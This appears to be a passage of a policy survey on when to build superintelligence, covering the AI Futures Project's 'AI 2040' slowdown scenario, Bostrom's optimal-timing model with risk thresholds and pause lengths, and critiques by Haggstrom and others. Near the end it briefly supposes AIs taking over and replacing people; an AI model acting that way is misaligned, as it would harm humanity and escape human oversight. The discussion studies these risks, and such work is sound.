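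*AI 2040* describes the kind of deal the AI Futures Project wants. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, and each government could verify that the other was keeping its promise. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

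The slowdown is meant to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, but most people would still experience a decade of enormous, rapid change. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The group would also accept a stricter deal, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would forbid superintelligence until someone could develop it safely. Its drafters think racing would be worse, though they admit that under the deal the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

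The politics are the hardest part. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario requires political leaders to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by about 2028. The reader also thought a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. Kokotajlo accepts that politicians may not listen, but thinks it is still good to recommend what would work.

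The fallback has a problem too, because if the United States paused alone for longer than its lead, it would have to resume from behind, which the fallback is supposed to avoid. A pause that begins before China agrees therefore has to be short or easy for China to match. The group published the scenario in July, when its forecast timelines were longer, so negotiators might now have less time than they do in the scenario.

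### Bostrom: hurry, then wait

Nick Bostrom makes the most explicit case for moving fast in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never doing so. An average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

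(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. The result relies heavily on very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting for safety research is usually a better option than either extreme. In the model, people have a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after it, and the AI risk shrinks at a rate *r*. Another month of waiting gains more life than it costs until the risk has fallen to

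(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The table combines that limit with waiting times from Bostrom's basic model. The yearly fall is a share of the risk that remains.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
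| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research progresses very slowly, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme. If it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. At rates in between, a wait of nine years or more can be best, even in a model that counts only people alive now.

Bostrom then separates the time before AGI is possible from a deliberate pause just before its full deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once researchers have the real system to study, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best choice would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

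On those rates, if developers skipped the five years and went straight to the same pause, the chance that everyone dies would rise from 20 per cent to about 26 per cent. But about 12 per cent of people alive today would die during those five years anyway, so someone who counts only the interests of people now living can consider the extra risk worth taking.

Speeding AI up can save much less time if AGI is only a year away. If AGI were available today, the best pause in a similar scenario would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent. For anyone who accepts the November forecasts, the paper is now mainly an argument for a pause much longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

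The best launch date also depends on the death rate from other causes. If medicine cut death rates to the post-superintelligence level without superintelligence, the best pause, starting from a 50 per cent risk, would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore bring the best date forward.

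Bostrom is fairly positive about a leading company using its lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that such leads are now a few months at most. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to try again when it matters. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects with less public oversight. A temporary ban could become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits. He summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

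In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's argument reckless and objects that it leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly says that he left them out and plans to consider them in later work. Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to publish on first.

That choice greatly changes the answer. If the goal is the survival of humanity, whoever is alive, the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe replaces the yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent in the calculation. That risk is about 0.09 per cent on Toby Ord's estimates. If the AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk is below 1 per cent, instead of 19 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait grows from about 9 years to 39. Even if the other dangers came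 to 1 per cent a year, the wait would be about 17 years.

An earlier model of this kind, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggested that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk, so better safety techniques might not always reduce the overall danger. An executive who used the reasoning in Bostrom's model would therefore launch much earlier than someone trying to protect humanity's future.

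Some people doubt that concern for the far future favours delay at all. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, an asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that took over could build an advanced civilisation. That civilisation would matter only if the AIs had lives worth living or created something else of value, which nobody can currently guarantee. It would also do little for the people the AIs replaced, whose interests are the whole basis of Bostrom's argument.

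Even if we count only people alive now, we still have to work out what they want. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a surgery patient normally has a say in the operation. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young also care about their ageing parents. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Getting that consent would also take time, and a company that went ahead without it would be deciding for everyone.
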